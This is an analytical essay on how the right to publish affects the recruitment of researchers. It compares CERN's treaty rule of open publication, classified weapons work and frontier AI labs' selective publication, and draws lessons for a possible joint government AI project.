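# Freedom to publish as a draw for researchers to international science projects

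## What the right to publish covers

Freedom to publish means that scientists can make research results public by sending a paper to a journal, posting it online or presenting it at a conference. Employers differ widely in how much of this freedom they allow. University researchers mostly have it, physicists who design nuclear weapons mostly do not, and company researchers have it for only some results. A publication right is a guarantee that an employee can make research results public under their own name, within stated limits.

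The right to publish matters in hiring because credit for published work is part of a scientist's reward. An employer who withholds that credit may have to pay more, and some candidates may turn the job down at any salary. The size of these effects matters to governments that might develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together, since they would need scarce researchers and would also have secrets to keep. Particle physics and nuclear weapons design are two precedents. Both employed physicists after 1945, but the governments that funded them set opposite rules on publishing.

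### Five things an employer can grant or withhold

A recruiter who tells a candidate "you can publish here" may be promising any of five things: permission to release results, release without long delay, control over the wording, credit as an author, and freedom to speak after leaving. An employer can grant one of these and refuse another, so two jobs offered with the same promise may differ greatly.

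Without permission to publish, the other four hardly matter. Suppose a chemist at a battery company finds an electrolyte that doubles the life of a cell, and the company keeps it as a trade secret, so no paper ever appears. The company may even block a paper that leaves out the recipe. The economist Paul David (2003) pointed out in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* that knowing something can be done is already an important step towards working out how, so the bare result can help a competitor.

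Governments have a stronger instrument, classification, which legally bans disclosing information to anyone without government clearance. Many secret programmes also limit what staff inside a project may learn about each other's work, a practice called compartmentalization. If the chemist had found the electrolyte in such a programme, a colleague with full clearance at the next bench might never have heard of it. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), the policy under which the university refuses secret research, treats a project as secret if a team member without access to the confidential data could not participate fully in all the intellectually significant work.

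A government can also restrict release without classifying anything. US export law controls technical information about items on the munitions list, an official catalogue of military goods, but exempts information that is already public. University research done in the United States can qualify for this exemption as fundamental research. According to Stanford University's *Export Controls Decision Tree*, research done abroad cannot, and remains controlled unless it meets one of the other tests for public information. A team with laboratories in the United States and abroad could therefore find that a result is exempt if produced in its US laboratory but controlled if produced abroad.

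A delay with an end date is a milder restriction. An embargo is a fixed delay between when a researcher finishes a paper and when the employer allows its release. Suppose a biologist's sponsor may hold any manuscript for 90 days while lawyers file a patent. A biologist who finishes in March can publish in June, and has lost little unless another group published the same result first. Even universities that value openness accept such terms. Stanford normally allows sponsors up to 90 days. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* policy gives a sponsor 60 days to check for its own confidential data, 90 to screen for patents, and no more than 90 when both apply. For clinical trials run at several sites, Stanford accepts up to 24 months after the last site finishes, provided that its investigator can publish without restriction afterwards. A review with no deadline is a more serious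 restriction, because the employer can stop a paper without ever refusing it.

An employer's control over a paper's wording is easy to overlook because the paper still comes out. Employers usually exercise this control through prepublication review, in which an employer or government checks a paper before release and can delay, change or block it. Suppose an engineer at a carmaker writes that a new brake failed in 3 of 40 trials, and the reviewers clear the paper on condition that the sentence becomes "performed well in most trials". The paper comes out on time and under the engineer's name, but it misleads readers. Stanford treats this danger separately from delay. A sponsor may read and comment on a manuscript, but the university will not sign an agreement if it has reason to expect that the sponsor would suppress the manuscript or impose substantive changes. A sponsor who has lent confidential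 information may object to its disclosure, but must identify the exact sentences. The power to edit matters most in fields where an honest finding can embarrass the employer, and the clearest example is research into the faults of a company's own products.

The right to publish also covers being named as an author. Suppose a statistician at a government agency devises a better way to forecast floods, and the agency publishes the method as its own work with no list of authors. The public still gets the method, but the statistician loses nearly all the career benefit of publishing, because the next employer has only the statistician's word for who did the work.

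The last component is the freedom to discuss the work after leaving. Suppose a programmer's contract with a software firm bars any discussion of its unpublished experiments for five years. If a university group publishes a result two years after the programmer leaves, and one of those experiments had shown it to be wrong, the programmer can't say so. Classification is more restrictive than most contracts because the duty of secrecy lasts until the government lifts it, however long ago the person changed jobs. A candidate who accepts an offer with such restrictions may therefore be giving up part of the value of their next job.

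### Why scientists want to publish

Credit in science goes mainly to whoever publishes a finding first, a rule scholars call priority. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Normative Structure of Science*, treated science as a culture with its own values and customs rather than as a method or a body of facts. His later work made priority central to how that culture rewards people. The economists Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, then examined the purpose of priority as a basis for distributing rewards and how well it fits with the norm that scientists disclose their findings.

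David's later essay explains why science rewards researchers for publishing first. An employer can see whether a researcher turns up and gives lectures, but cannot tell from hours worked whether the research is any good, so it has to reward results. Exploratory research is also risky, and few people would take it up if a run of bad luck left them with no income. Researchers therefore receive a fixed salary and a variable reward that depends on what other experts think of their findings. A second paper that reports the same discovery adds little beyond some confirmation, unlike a second ton of coal, which is worth about as much as the first. So the variable reward must go to the person who made the discovery first, and a researcher can establish that only by making the finding public. This gives researchers a selfish reason to share their findings, which is why a system full of ambitious rivals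 produces so much shared knowledge.

The reward is mostly not money. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, the economist Scott Stern (1999) listed its parts: credit from later researchers who build on the discovery, a reputation for ability among colleagues, positions at prestigious institutions, and resources for further research. Researchers race to be first because the runner-up gets so little. Stern's examples include the dispute between Newton and Leibniz over calculus and the race to find the structure of DNA.

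Races also make the length of an embargo matter more. Suppose that rival groups would, between them, reach the same result at random times, on average once every two years. The chance that at least one does so during a delay of *d* years is 1 − e^(−*d*/2), which is about 12 percent for a delay of 90 days and about 63 percent for 24 months. With twice as many rivals, the 90-day figure rises to about 22 percent. Researchers in a fast-moving field therefore run a real risk of losing the credit during a delay that a historian would barely notice.

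Employers also use papers to judge candidates. A hiring committee can read a candidate's published work, count how often others have cited it and ask experts what they think of it. It can do none of this with a secret report. At Stanford, scholarly work that the university's advisory board cannot scrutinize does not count towards appointment or promotion, and the university does not accept secret theses for degrees.

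Researchers also want to publish because they want to be right. Publication lets people with no stake in a finding examine it, and some of them will try to repeat the work or find flaws in the argument. David noted that scientists trust a result less when they cannot learn the method behind it, and compared such results to "magical performances". A researcher's colleagues in a closed organization may be excellent, but they share an employer, often share assumptions, and may hesitate to undermine a project their manager has backed.

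Some researchers also believe that knowledge should be open. In Merton's account of scientific norms, which David summarized, findings belong to the community, and discoverers should not withhold them for private interest. It is hard to say how many scientists live by this, and David himself observed that people endorse the norms in public whether or not they follow them. Stern argued that scientists must have a "taste" for science, because their incomes stay fairly flat over a career and the biggest prizes come so late that ambition for money or rank doesn't adequately explain why they do the work. His argument, though, concerns recognition from peers and the freedom to pursue one's own questions, and a scientist can want both while caring very little whether the public reads the work.

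### When a substitute will do

These motives look alike from outside because each leads researchers to publish many papers. Observers can distinguish them when an employer forbids publication and offers something else instead.

If researchers want their peers' respect and most of the people whose opinion they value work in the same laboratory, an internal seminar, a secret journal or a prize ceremony for cleared staff may give them much of what a public paper would. These substitutes fail under compartmentalization, which keeps colleagues in the laboratory from seeing the work too. Researchers who need proof of ability for their next job may accept a famous employer's name and a strong reference, or an embargo that ends before they expect to move. Those who want their work checked may accept review by a panel of cleared outside experts, although the employer picks the panel and its members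 cannot discuss the work with the rest of the field.

Secret prizes and higher salaries do not satisfy a researcher who wants knowledge to be open, because the knowledge stays secret. But such a researcher may accept terms that others would not. Anonymous release after a year, for example, would satisfy someone who believes in openness but would be worth little to someone building a reputation.

An employer therefore cannot tell how much secrecy will hurt it from the number of scientists who say that publishing matters to them, because the harm also depends on why it matters. Money and a good internal culture can win back most of those who want recognition, but no amount of spending will keep those who want openness for its own sake. The jobs that researchers take and refuse are better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give, since David's remark about professed norms applies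 to surveys too.

### Three regimes

David distinguished open science, funded by the public or by private foundations, from commercial research under proprietary rules and defence research with restricted access. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does open science under a treaty that requires it to make its results generally available. Nuclear weapons laboratories do defence research under classification. Frontier AI labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general AI models, do commercial research and publish some of it but keep the rest private.

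| Regime | Default rule | Who decides | What happens to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Results become public | Member states, by treaty | States may go to court or expel a member |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Weapons work stays secret | Government classification officials | Loss of clearance, possibly prison |
| Frontier AI labs | Some results come out | Company managers and reviewers | Dismissal, possibly a lawsuit |

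The last column covers disclosure by employees at a weapons laboratory or an AI company, but at CERN it covers the organization withholding results. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a dispute between member states that the governing council cannot settle goes to the International Court of Justice, unless those states agree on another route. Two-thirds of all the members can also remove a state that fails in its obligations. Both procedures deal with states, so a physicist with a blocked paper could not invoke either. The publication clause also sets no terms for delay, wording or authorship. CERN's treaty thus guarantees the release of results, which is only one of the five things a researcher might want.

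What researchers at AI companies may publish depends largely on the kind of research. Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended, finding their flaws and keeping them under human oversight. Capabilities research is work on making the systems more able, and labs tend to keep its methods secret because competitors could copy them. A company can adopt selective publication, a rule under which it releases safety research by default and withholds capabilities research. The two kinds are not always easy to separate, since a paper that explains how to find a flaw in a model may also show others how to exploit it or how to build a better model.

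A joint AI project is a proposed organization through which several governments would develop advanced AI together. It would have to choose among these rules or combine them. The nearest thing to one so far is a European laboratory for which seven states and the European Commission are pooling public computing power and private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Members of a joint AI project would want it to appeal to scientists as CERN does, while guarding results that they may treat as security secrets. CERN's founders could let each state withhold sensitive information it already had, but a joint AI project would itself produce sensitive information.

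## Three views of how much it matters in recruiting

A government that wanted to keep its AI results secret would need to know how many researchers it would lose as a result. People who have hired AI researchers, or plan to, disagree about this. Some think publication is essential, because the best scientists will not join or stay at a place that stops them publishing. Others think it is replaceable, because pay, computing power, colleagues and a sense of mission matter more to researchers. A middle view is that selective publication is enough for safety researchers, because they want to publish their safety findings and care much less about publishing the rest.

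### Publication as essential

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was directing FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory, in 2016. Asked in London that year how Facebook attracted people who could work anywhere, he said it offered them open research. The journalist Sam Shead, in *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds might...*, quotes him as saying that publishing at FAIR was "not just a possibility, it's a requirement", because "the currency of the career as a scientist is the intellectual impact". LeCun said that an employer who forbids researchers to tell anyone what they are doing will "basically ruin their career".

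If LeCun is right, the damage to a researcher's career grows with time. Someone who spends four years in a closed laboratory leaves with a four-year gap in their public record, while a rival at FAIR could publish throughout. A higher salary makes up for lost credit only while the employer pays it, but the gap affects every later job application. The employer would therefore also have to pay for lost prospects, which are greatest for the most promising researchers.

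LeCun's remarks fitted a complaint that academics were already making about Apple. Shead wrote that its researchers could attend conferences but gave no talks about Apple's work and named their employer only when asked. A year earlier Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had criticized the company in an interview with Bloomberg, saying that "the really strong people don't want to go into a closed environment" (9to5Mac, 2015). According to BGR's *How Apple's Obsession With Secrecy Hurts Its Software*, Bengio thought candidates would choose based on who they would work with, whether they would stay part of the scientific community, and how much freedom they would have.

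Bengio put colleagues first on that list, which suggests that an employer could lose more people through secrecy than the ones it puts off directly. Suppose ten researchers turn down a laboratory because it is closed, and each refusal leads on average to 0.3 more, from people who had hoped to work with those who refused. The total is 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14. If each refusal leads to 0.7 more, the total is about 33. A survey that asked candidates only about secrecy would count only the first ten.

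Neither LeCun nor Bengio was neutral, since LeCun was recruiting for one of Apple's competitors and Bengio worked at a university, where open research is the norm. Despite its secrecy, Apple also hired Russ Salakhutdinov, a leading AI scientist, as its director of AI research. His case is ambiguous, however, because he kept his post at Carnegie Mellon University and so did not give up a job in open science.

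LeCun's own departure from Meta, formerly Facebook, is a better test of whether researchers will stay. In 2025 the company introduced stricter internal review of FAIR's papers. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* relayed a report that he considered resigning that September, partly because Meta had made someone else chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratories. He later left. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* summarized his account at the VivaTech conference, where he said that Meta had pulled FAIR into the short-term goals of a new unit and that there was also talk of restricting publications. Even the best-known champion of the right to publish thus had several reasons to leave, and the tighter review might not have been enough by itself.

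### Publication as replaceable

On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI was founded, its cofounder Ilya Sutskever emailed another cofounder, Elon Musk, about an essay that questioned whether AI research should be open. As Sutskever summarized the argument, AI might improve very suddenly and a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one, in which case releasing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

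The parenthetical remark about recruitment did not attract attention for years. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a post about its dispute with Musk, but the quotation in the body of the post ended just before that remark. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), in the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduced the whole message from the court documents in *Musk v. Altman*.

Sutskever agreed with LeCun that openness helped with hiring at the time, but he did not expect it to remain necessary. His email gives no reason, but the cost of research may be one. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI, and its founders realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. When research costs that much, universities can let researchers publish but can't provide the computers they need,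 so anyone who wants to work on the most capable models has to join a lab that has them. By then a leading lab also has strong researchers, who attract others whatever the rules on papers. That attraction can keep a closed lab fully staffed if it is ahead, though it would multiply the losses of a lab that secrecy had already weakened.

However, an employer can use this tactic only so often, because people who joined for the openness may leave when it ends, and later candidates will discount any promise of it. The email also records what one founder expected researchers to tolerate, which is weaker evidence than what they actually tolerated.

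Advocates of a secret government project claim that researchers will accept far worse conditions than a ban on papers. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and submit to "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". He expected them to join out of duty, and because the work would be the most important thing they ever did. They would also still be among their peers, since the small circle of AI researchers in San Francisco would move together. He did not rely on pay to attract them, and conceded that the site would probably lack the comforts they were used to.

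For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed AI researchers, intelligence officials and security specialists about how to protect a US project to build AI far more capable than people. They write that the necessary measures "slow down research and frustrate researchers". They also recommend building far from cities, and admit that some researchers used to San Francisco may not want to move somewhere remote and live under surveillance. But many researchers see this work as "a calling rather than a job", and the Harrises "suspect" that many of the best would accept the conditions rather than be "left behind".

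Their report also contains a reason to doubt that publication would be the project's main recruiting problem. A senior researcher at a leading US lab told them that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad. A project with strict vetting would lose some of these people to rejections or long waits for clearance, even if they had no interest in publishing. Anyone who later compared the project's staff with a company's would have to distinguish researchers who declined to join from those the project did not admit.

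Both works are forecasts by people who think such a project is necessary, and "suspect" accurately describes the strength of their evidence. Aschenbrenner's model is the Manhattan Project, which recruited its physicists during a world war. He also expects the leading labs to merge into the project, which would leave researchers with few other places to do the same work. If they joined under those conditions and could not easily leave, their presence would be weak evidence of how much they valued publishing. A joint AI project that had to compete with companies for staff would find recruiting harder.

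### Selective publication as enough

In *Career Update*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) explained his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. He wrote that research on security and on the flaws of machine learning "should be open by default", because no single organization can work out alone how to make AI safe. He did not ask for the same openness about other work. As he understood it, Anthropic treats safety as research and publishes it, but does not count training the best models or designing products as research and keeps that work private. He said this approach matched his own philosophy of publishing security work.

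Safety researchers may have good reason to care more about publishing some papers than others. A method that stops models from deceiving their users protects people only where developers adopt it. If one lab in five has the method, the other four go on releasing models without it. Secrecy would therefore defeat the purpose of a safety researcher's work as well as deny them credit for it. The same researcher may lose very little when an employer withholds a method that makes training cheaper, which is worth most to the company when no competitor has it, because someone else would have written that paper.

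In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already distinguished openness about safety from openness about source code, science and capabilities. He judged openness about safety measures plausibly good both for people alive today and for future generations, but found the long-run effects of openness in general much harder to assess. His argument is about the public good rather than recruitment, but governments could adopt selective publication for that reason and gain the recruiting benefit as well.

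The overlap between safety and capabilities research is this rule's main weakness, because a safety finding may reveal how a model was built. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce highly rated ones. Researchers meant it to make models behave as intended, but it also made chatbots commercially successful, and the profits paid for more capabilities research. The post also mentions interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because a technique for seeing how a model works may also show how to make it more efficient. One commenter argued that labs will not by default publish work on scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided.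 The commenter thought this work made up a large share of the labs' safety research and was useful for capabilities as well.

*On closed-door AI safety research* describes an interview study of self-driving car companies, which were reluctant to share crash data. Some interviewees feared that the data would expose how their machine-learning systems worked. The stakes are higher at a frontier AI lab. Researchers told the Harrises that some single insights could let a rival train a leading model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. An explanation that short would easily fit in the methods section of a safety paper.

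This difficulty is worse for recruiting than the number of blocked papers would suggest. If a researcher writes four safety papers a year and reviewers hold back one, the researcher may lose most of the credit for the year's work, because a technique that changes how everyone trains models is both more important than most and more likely to worry a reviewer. Reviewers may also have motives unrelated to security. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the post's author that it was much harder to publish work there that described a problem without a solution. A company could use the overlap between safety and capabilities as a pretext for holding back results that merely embarrass it.

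Supporters of selective publication can answer that much safety research can be published without sensitive details. A researcher can often describe a flaw, the test that found it and how often it occurred without describing how the company trained the model. For harder cases, *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a trusted intermediary might judge which details are safe to share. Labs could also share sensitive findings with one another privately. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

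Private sharing would satisfy a researcher who mainly wants other labs to use a finding, but it would do much less for someone who needs a public record. An intermediary could help both if it decided quickly and the lab accepted its decisions. Without such an arrangement, researchers depend on their managers' goodwill. Carlini acknowledged that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances.

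### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four points, and evidence could settle each of them separately.

**How much pay do researchers forgo to publish?** The pay premium for silence is the extra pay a researcher requires to take a job that bars publication over the same job that allows it. If the premium is 20 percent, a closed lab must offer $240,000 to match an open lab's offer of $200,000. A premium of that size would suggest that publication is replaceable, since a rich employer could easily afford it. A premium that doubled salaries, or many candidates who refused at any salary, would suggest that publication is essential. If the premium were high for a complete ban but close to zero when researchers could still publish safety papers, selective publication would be enough. Wage studies can miss people who refuse outright, because they never appear on a closed employer's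 payroll.

**Do the strongest researchers care most?** Bengio thought that the strongest researchers avoid closed places, while the Harrises suspect that many of the best would come anyway. Either could be right, because able researchers have the most credit to lose, but a famous one can also go a few years without publishing and keep their reputation. The answer affects how much an employer loses through secrecy. If one candidate in ten refuses to work in secret, and refusal is unrelated to ability, the employer loses about a tenth of the group's potential discoveries. It loses half of the important ones if the tenth who refuse would have made that half. A premium that rose steeply with ability would therefore support the view that publication is essential, even if the average premium were small, while a flat or falling premium would support the view that money and mission can replace it.

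**Do safety researchers differ from others?** The selective publication view depends most on this question. It gains support if safety researchers choose labs that publish safety work over labs that don't, at similar pay and with similar access to models, and don't mind secrecy about training methods. If they take fully closed jobs as readily as capabilities researchers do, publication is replaceable for them too. If they turn down labs that restrict only capabilities papers, even a generous selective rule won't attract them. Job moves are hard to interpret because the labs that publish more safety research may also be the ones whose mission safety researchers prefer.

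How much the freedom to publish matters in recruiting depends partly on whether it has a good substitute. The main candidates are secret journals and seminars, cleared reviewers, and private sharing between labs. If closed institutions have used these to keep able scientists for decades, including in peacetime and against open competitors, then they can replace open publication with only a modest loss. If those institutions also had to let staff publish their less sensitive work, selective publication looks like the least an employer can offer. LeCun was right if able people kept leaving until they could publish freely.

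## CERN's treaty rule and what draws its researchers

CERN's member states agreed to a rule of open publication in 1953, before construction of the laboratory began, and have kept it ever since. If a right to publish draws scientists, it should help to draw them to CERN. But its effect is hard to separate from that of CERN's machines, which physicists can't find anywhere else.

### Two rules in one sentence

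Under a single sentence in Article II of its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its experimental and theoretical results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The same sentence appears in the original treaty text in the British foreign ministry's archive, FCDO (1960), although the members have since rewritten the preceding provision, on CERN's seat.

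CERN's rule against military work restricts what it researches, but not how readers use its findings. By contrast, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, Russia, declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", as quoted in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). CERN could not enforce such a rule, because anyone, including a weapons designer, can read its published papers.

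The publication rule requires CERN to release its results but lets it choose how. On a plain reading, a public report or a preprint (a paper posted online before a journal has accepted it) would satisfy the treaty as well as a journal article would.

CERN's ban on military work and its duty to release its results are each easier to keep because of the other. A laboratory that does no military work has fewer secrets, and one that must release its results would struggle to do military work unnoticed. The founders cared a great deal about this second effect.

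### Why the founders chose openness

Lew Kowarski, a physicist who directed one of CERN's four planning groups, traced the laboratory to two aims that converged after the war in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961). Scientists wanted equipment that no single European country would pay for, and statesmen wanted joint projects that would make European unity visible. Nuclear physics suited both groups. Atomic energy attracted public money, but it also "invited security-mindedness and separatism". The planners therefore chose high-energy physics, which uses accelerators to study particles smaller than atoms. It was close enough to atomic research for its successes to help national programmes, and far enough away to avoid the secrets of uranium fission.

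CERN has no reactor for the same reason. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional European laboratories at a UNESCO conference in June 1950. The historian John Krige recounts in Physics Today (2004) that Rabi insisted a reactor would wreck any joint effort, because each government would put its national interest and its private atomic dealings with Washington first.

The most direct evidence on secrecy comes from Swiss archives. *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* (Strasser, 2009) describes a meeting of Swiss physicists in Lucerne in October 1951. A few warned that a laboratory with military aims would be of limited scientific interest, because they would lose control of its programme and could not share results freely. They did not want a copy of the American national laboratories, with their culture of secrecy. The Swiss government took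 up these concerns the following month, telling its delegates to the founding conference that Switzerland would take part only if the organization was open to all European nations, had civilian aims, and did nothing "secret in any way".

Switzerland had leverage because Geneva was a likely site, and it wanted to protect its neutrality in the Cold War. It objected to joint military work with other states, though not to weapons research itself, since it had its own atomic bomb programme. Albert Picot, a Geneva politician in the delegation, wanted UNESCO to go on hosting the negotiations because UNESCO was "a glass house" that nobody could suspect of hiding military secrets. He later defended the laboratory with a similar argument, telling the Swiss parliament that countries build atomic bombs in extremely secret places. Openness would thus prove to suspicious neighbours and Swiss voters that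 CERN was harmless. Geneva's Communist Party forced a referendum on the laboratory, which CERN's supporters won with more than 70 percent of the vote.

The Swiss delegation also proposed changes to the treaty text, preserved in the European Council for Nuclear Research's *New Draft for Articles II and III* (1953). This links the Swiss to the publication clause but does not establish that they wrote it. Other governments publicized the result. Within a month of the signing, a British minister assured Parliament that CERN's findings would be public (Hansard, 1953).

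The loss of European scientists to the United States appears mainly in later accounts. Krige's article lists reversing this brain drain among the founders' hopes, and presents Felix Bloch, the Nobel laureate who came from Stanford to be CERN's first director-general, as the emblem of that reversal. The article cites no document for the claim. The French diplomat François de Rose, who chaired the founding conference, recalled in *Origins* (2014) a conversation with Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. By his account, Oppenheimer thought it would be "fundamentally unhealthy" if Europeans had to go to the United States or the Soviet Union to do their research. De Rose also named complete freedom of communication as one of the founders' goals. He was a witness, but he was writing more than sixty years later about a laboratory that had become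 famous, and whose origins Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) calls a "foundational myth".

Kowarski's narrative, written half a century earlier, gives neither the brain drain nor the freedom to publish as a motive, though he reprints a 1949 message in which the physicist Louis de Broglie hoped that a shared laboratory would help publications circulate more easily between countries. Even in the accounts that stress the brain drain, the remedy was equipment. Oppenheimer worried that research would soon need more money and industry than any one European country had. According to CERN's anniversary history, the founders expected accelerators to keep scientists in Europe.

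Krige adds an American motive. US officials believed that their country had built radar and the atomic bomb on open research done abroad. They wanted Europe to keep producing basic physics, which would be even more useful if American physicists returned to weapons work. A place where Europeans freely discussed their latest results would also let American visitors judge how good foreign scientists were, including Soviet ones. Krige drew on a State Department report from 1950, but he made the link to CERN himself. When readers objected that he had neglected other founders, Krige replied in *CERN's Early History Revisited* (2005) that he had set out to show that Rabi had a foreign policy agenda.

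The records of the time therefore support several motives for openness, chiefly neutrality, trust between governments and the free exchange of results, but contain little evidence that recruitment was one. The closest argument is the warning from Lucerne that physicists would find a secret laboratory less interesting.

### Clauses that allow a delay

Later international projects copied the wording of CERN's rule and added a delay. The members of ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, agreed to release scientific results "after a reasonable period of time" to obtain legal protection, according to ITER's *Intellectual property*. The delay is mostly for filing patents. The European Space Agency must also make results widely available, but only "after prior use by the scientists responsible" for them, according to ESA's summary of its convention.

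The ESA and ITER clauses both serve the public less well than CERN's, but they would affect recruitment differently. If every image from a space telescope became public on the day it arrived, a rival who had built nothing could publish the first discovery ahead of an astronomer who had spent eight years building the camera. ESA's delay protects the astronomer's claim to credit, and could well make the job more attractive than immediate release would. Under ITER's clause, researchers wait to protect whoever will own the patent.

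CERN also allows some delay, despite its treaty. Its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) gives dissemination priority over revenue when the two conflict, but staff who develop a technology with commercial potential should report it internally and keep it out of the public domain until CERN decides whether to protect it. CERN must tell inventors within four weeks whether it will seek a patent. When a company pays for research, CERN keeps the right to publish the scientific results but may accept a "reasonable delay". It also signs confidentiality agreements to protect know-how that it cannot patent.

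These exceptions concern equipment such as magnets and detectors more than discoveries about particles. Ayass (2018), in *CERN's IP Policy*, counted 17 accelerator patents and 17 detector patents in CERN's portfolio, and none in computing. The wait is also short. If rival groups would reach the same result once every two years on average, a four-week delay gives them only about a 4 percent chance of reaching it first. Filing the patent would add to the delay, and the policy sets no limit on how long filing can take.

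### Openness or the machine

Rolf Heuer, CERN's director-general at its sixtieth anniversary, said in a statement published by CERN that its treaty commitments to do purely fundamental research and make all its work public had "made an important contribution to the Laboratory's attractiveness". He was an experienced insider marking the anniversary. He also credited the two commitments together, so his statement could apply equally to a physicist who came to avoid weapons work and one who came to publish.

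Kowarski had a different explanation. He thought a certain type of active mind finds a huge machine more stimulating than a worthy but vague goal such as the future of physics. Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, had insisted on building the largest and newest accelerator possible, and Kowarski believed this gave the project "an almost irresistible attraction".

CERN's first recruits seem to support his view. Between July 1953 and September 1954, governments had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, so CERN could offer only what Kowarski called a "moral commitment". Young scientists and engineers still left secure jobs to come to Geneva. By September 1954 CERN had a staff of 120, nearly half of them in the group designing its largest accelerator, the proton synchrotron. CERN did not finish that machine until November 1959, so anyone who joined to publish its discoveries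 had to wait at least five years. They could publish papers on accelerator design in the meantime, and the signed text gave them good reason to expect openness, but the machine is the simpler explanation for why they came.

Most of the scientists who use CERN today work elsewhere, typically at universities and other institutes, and come for its experiments. Ayass gave figures of 2,500 staff, 1,600 other paid personnel and 12,700 scientific users, so users made up about three-quarters of the total. For a physicist whose university already lets her publish openly, CERN's rule preserves a right she has but gives her no reason to prefer CERN to her own department. She has reason to go there for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring in which CERN collides protons, because no university could afford one. CERN's share of its cost was about 4.3 billion Swiss francs.

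But a university physicist may still need the publication rule in order to come to CERN. If CERN made its results secret, she would have to give up a right she has at home, and her university might not let her take part. Stanford, for example, refuses secret research. CERN could then lose whole departments, including physicists who would have accepted secrecy to use the machine. The rule can therefore be indispensable to CERN even if it draws no one there, and asking physicists why they came would tend to miss this.

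### One name among thousands

The right to publish at CERN brings little individual credit, at least on the large experiments. When the LHC's two biggest collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, combined their measurements of the mass of the Higgs boson in 2015, their paper had 5,154 authors. Such collaborations list their members alphabetically as authors, including people who built or ran the detector but took no part in the analysis.

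Suppose a collaboration of 3,000 experimenters publishes 100 papers a year and its members share the credit equally. Each member gets credit for one-thirtieth of a paper. Two theorists who write two papers together in the same year get credit for one paper each, thirty times as much. If credit worked this way, the experimenters would lose almost nothing by giving up their place on the author list.

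A hiring committee that wants to know what one member of ATLAS did has to look beyond the papers to conference talks, reference letters and the posts that person has held within the collaboration. Reputation therefore depends heavily on colleagues who saw the work. This resembles a secret laboratory where most of a researcher's peers are on the staff. It suggests that able people will accept a tiny share of public credit if the work is important enough and enough experts can see what they contribute.

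But the resemblance to a classified programme is limited. A senior physicist on ATLAS can describe a student's contribution in detail to a university on another continent, and the student can explain it at the interview. Neither could do this if the work were classified. For most experimenters at CERN, the freedom to talk about the work probably matters more than having their name on the paper. CERN's theorists, who write in small groups, would lose more from a restriction on authorship.

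### The dispute over Russian institutes

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the LHC collaborations stopped publishing normally because members disagreed over whether their papers should go on naming Russian and Belarusian institutes. The dispute had nothing to do with secrecy. According to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023), CERN's big experiments put all their publications on hold. Some articles still appeared in print. A list of papers kept by Novosibirsk State University includes CMS and ATLAS journal articles from June and July 2022, which the collaborations had probably submitted before the hold.

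After about a year of argument, board members of the four large LHC collaborations voted on three options, and CERN's management could announce the result by 13 February 2023, according to the slides in *Author list in publications* (Parsamyan and Tessarotto, 2023). Scientists at Russian and Belarusian institutes, and at JINR, would keep their names and personal identification numbers on papers. The papers would not name their institutes, describing each only as "covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". Journals would receive the full list of institutes privately. The papers would not thank Russian or Belarusian funding agencies, but an institute could ask for a certificate confirming its contribution. The collaborations expected to resume publishing once they had sorted out some technical details.

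Van Mechelen (2023), in *Science4Peace in difficult times*, compares the delay of papers by CERN's collaborations with what others did. The Belle II collaboration in Japan dropped every author's institute and country. DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, banned publications with co-authors from Russian institutes. Van Mechelen does not say how many papers CERN's collaborations delayed or whether the collaborations kept posting preprints, and reports no one leaving over the delay.

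If preprints continued, other physicists could read the results, CERN could argue that it had kept to its treaty, and authors lost mainly the journal's approval and a proper author list. If preprints stopped, the strongest publication rule in science failed to prevent results from being withheld for a year. Either way, the treaty gave individual physicists no way to end the hold.

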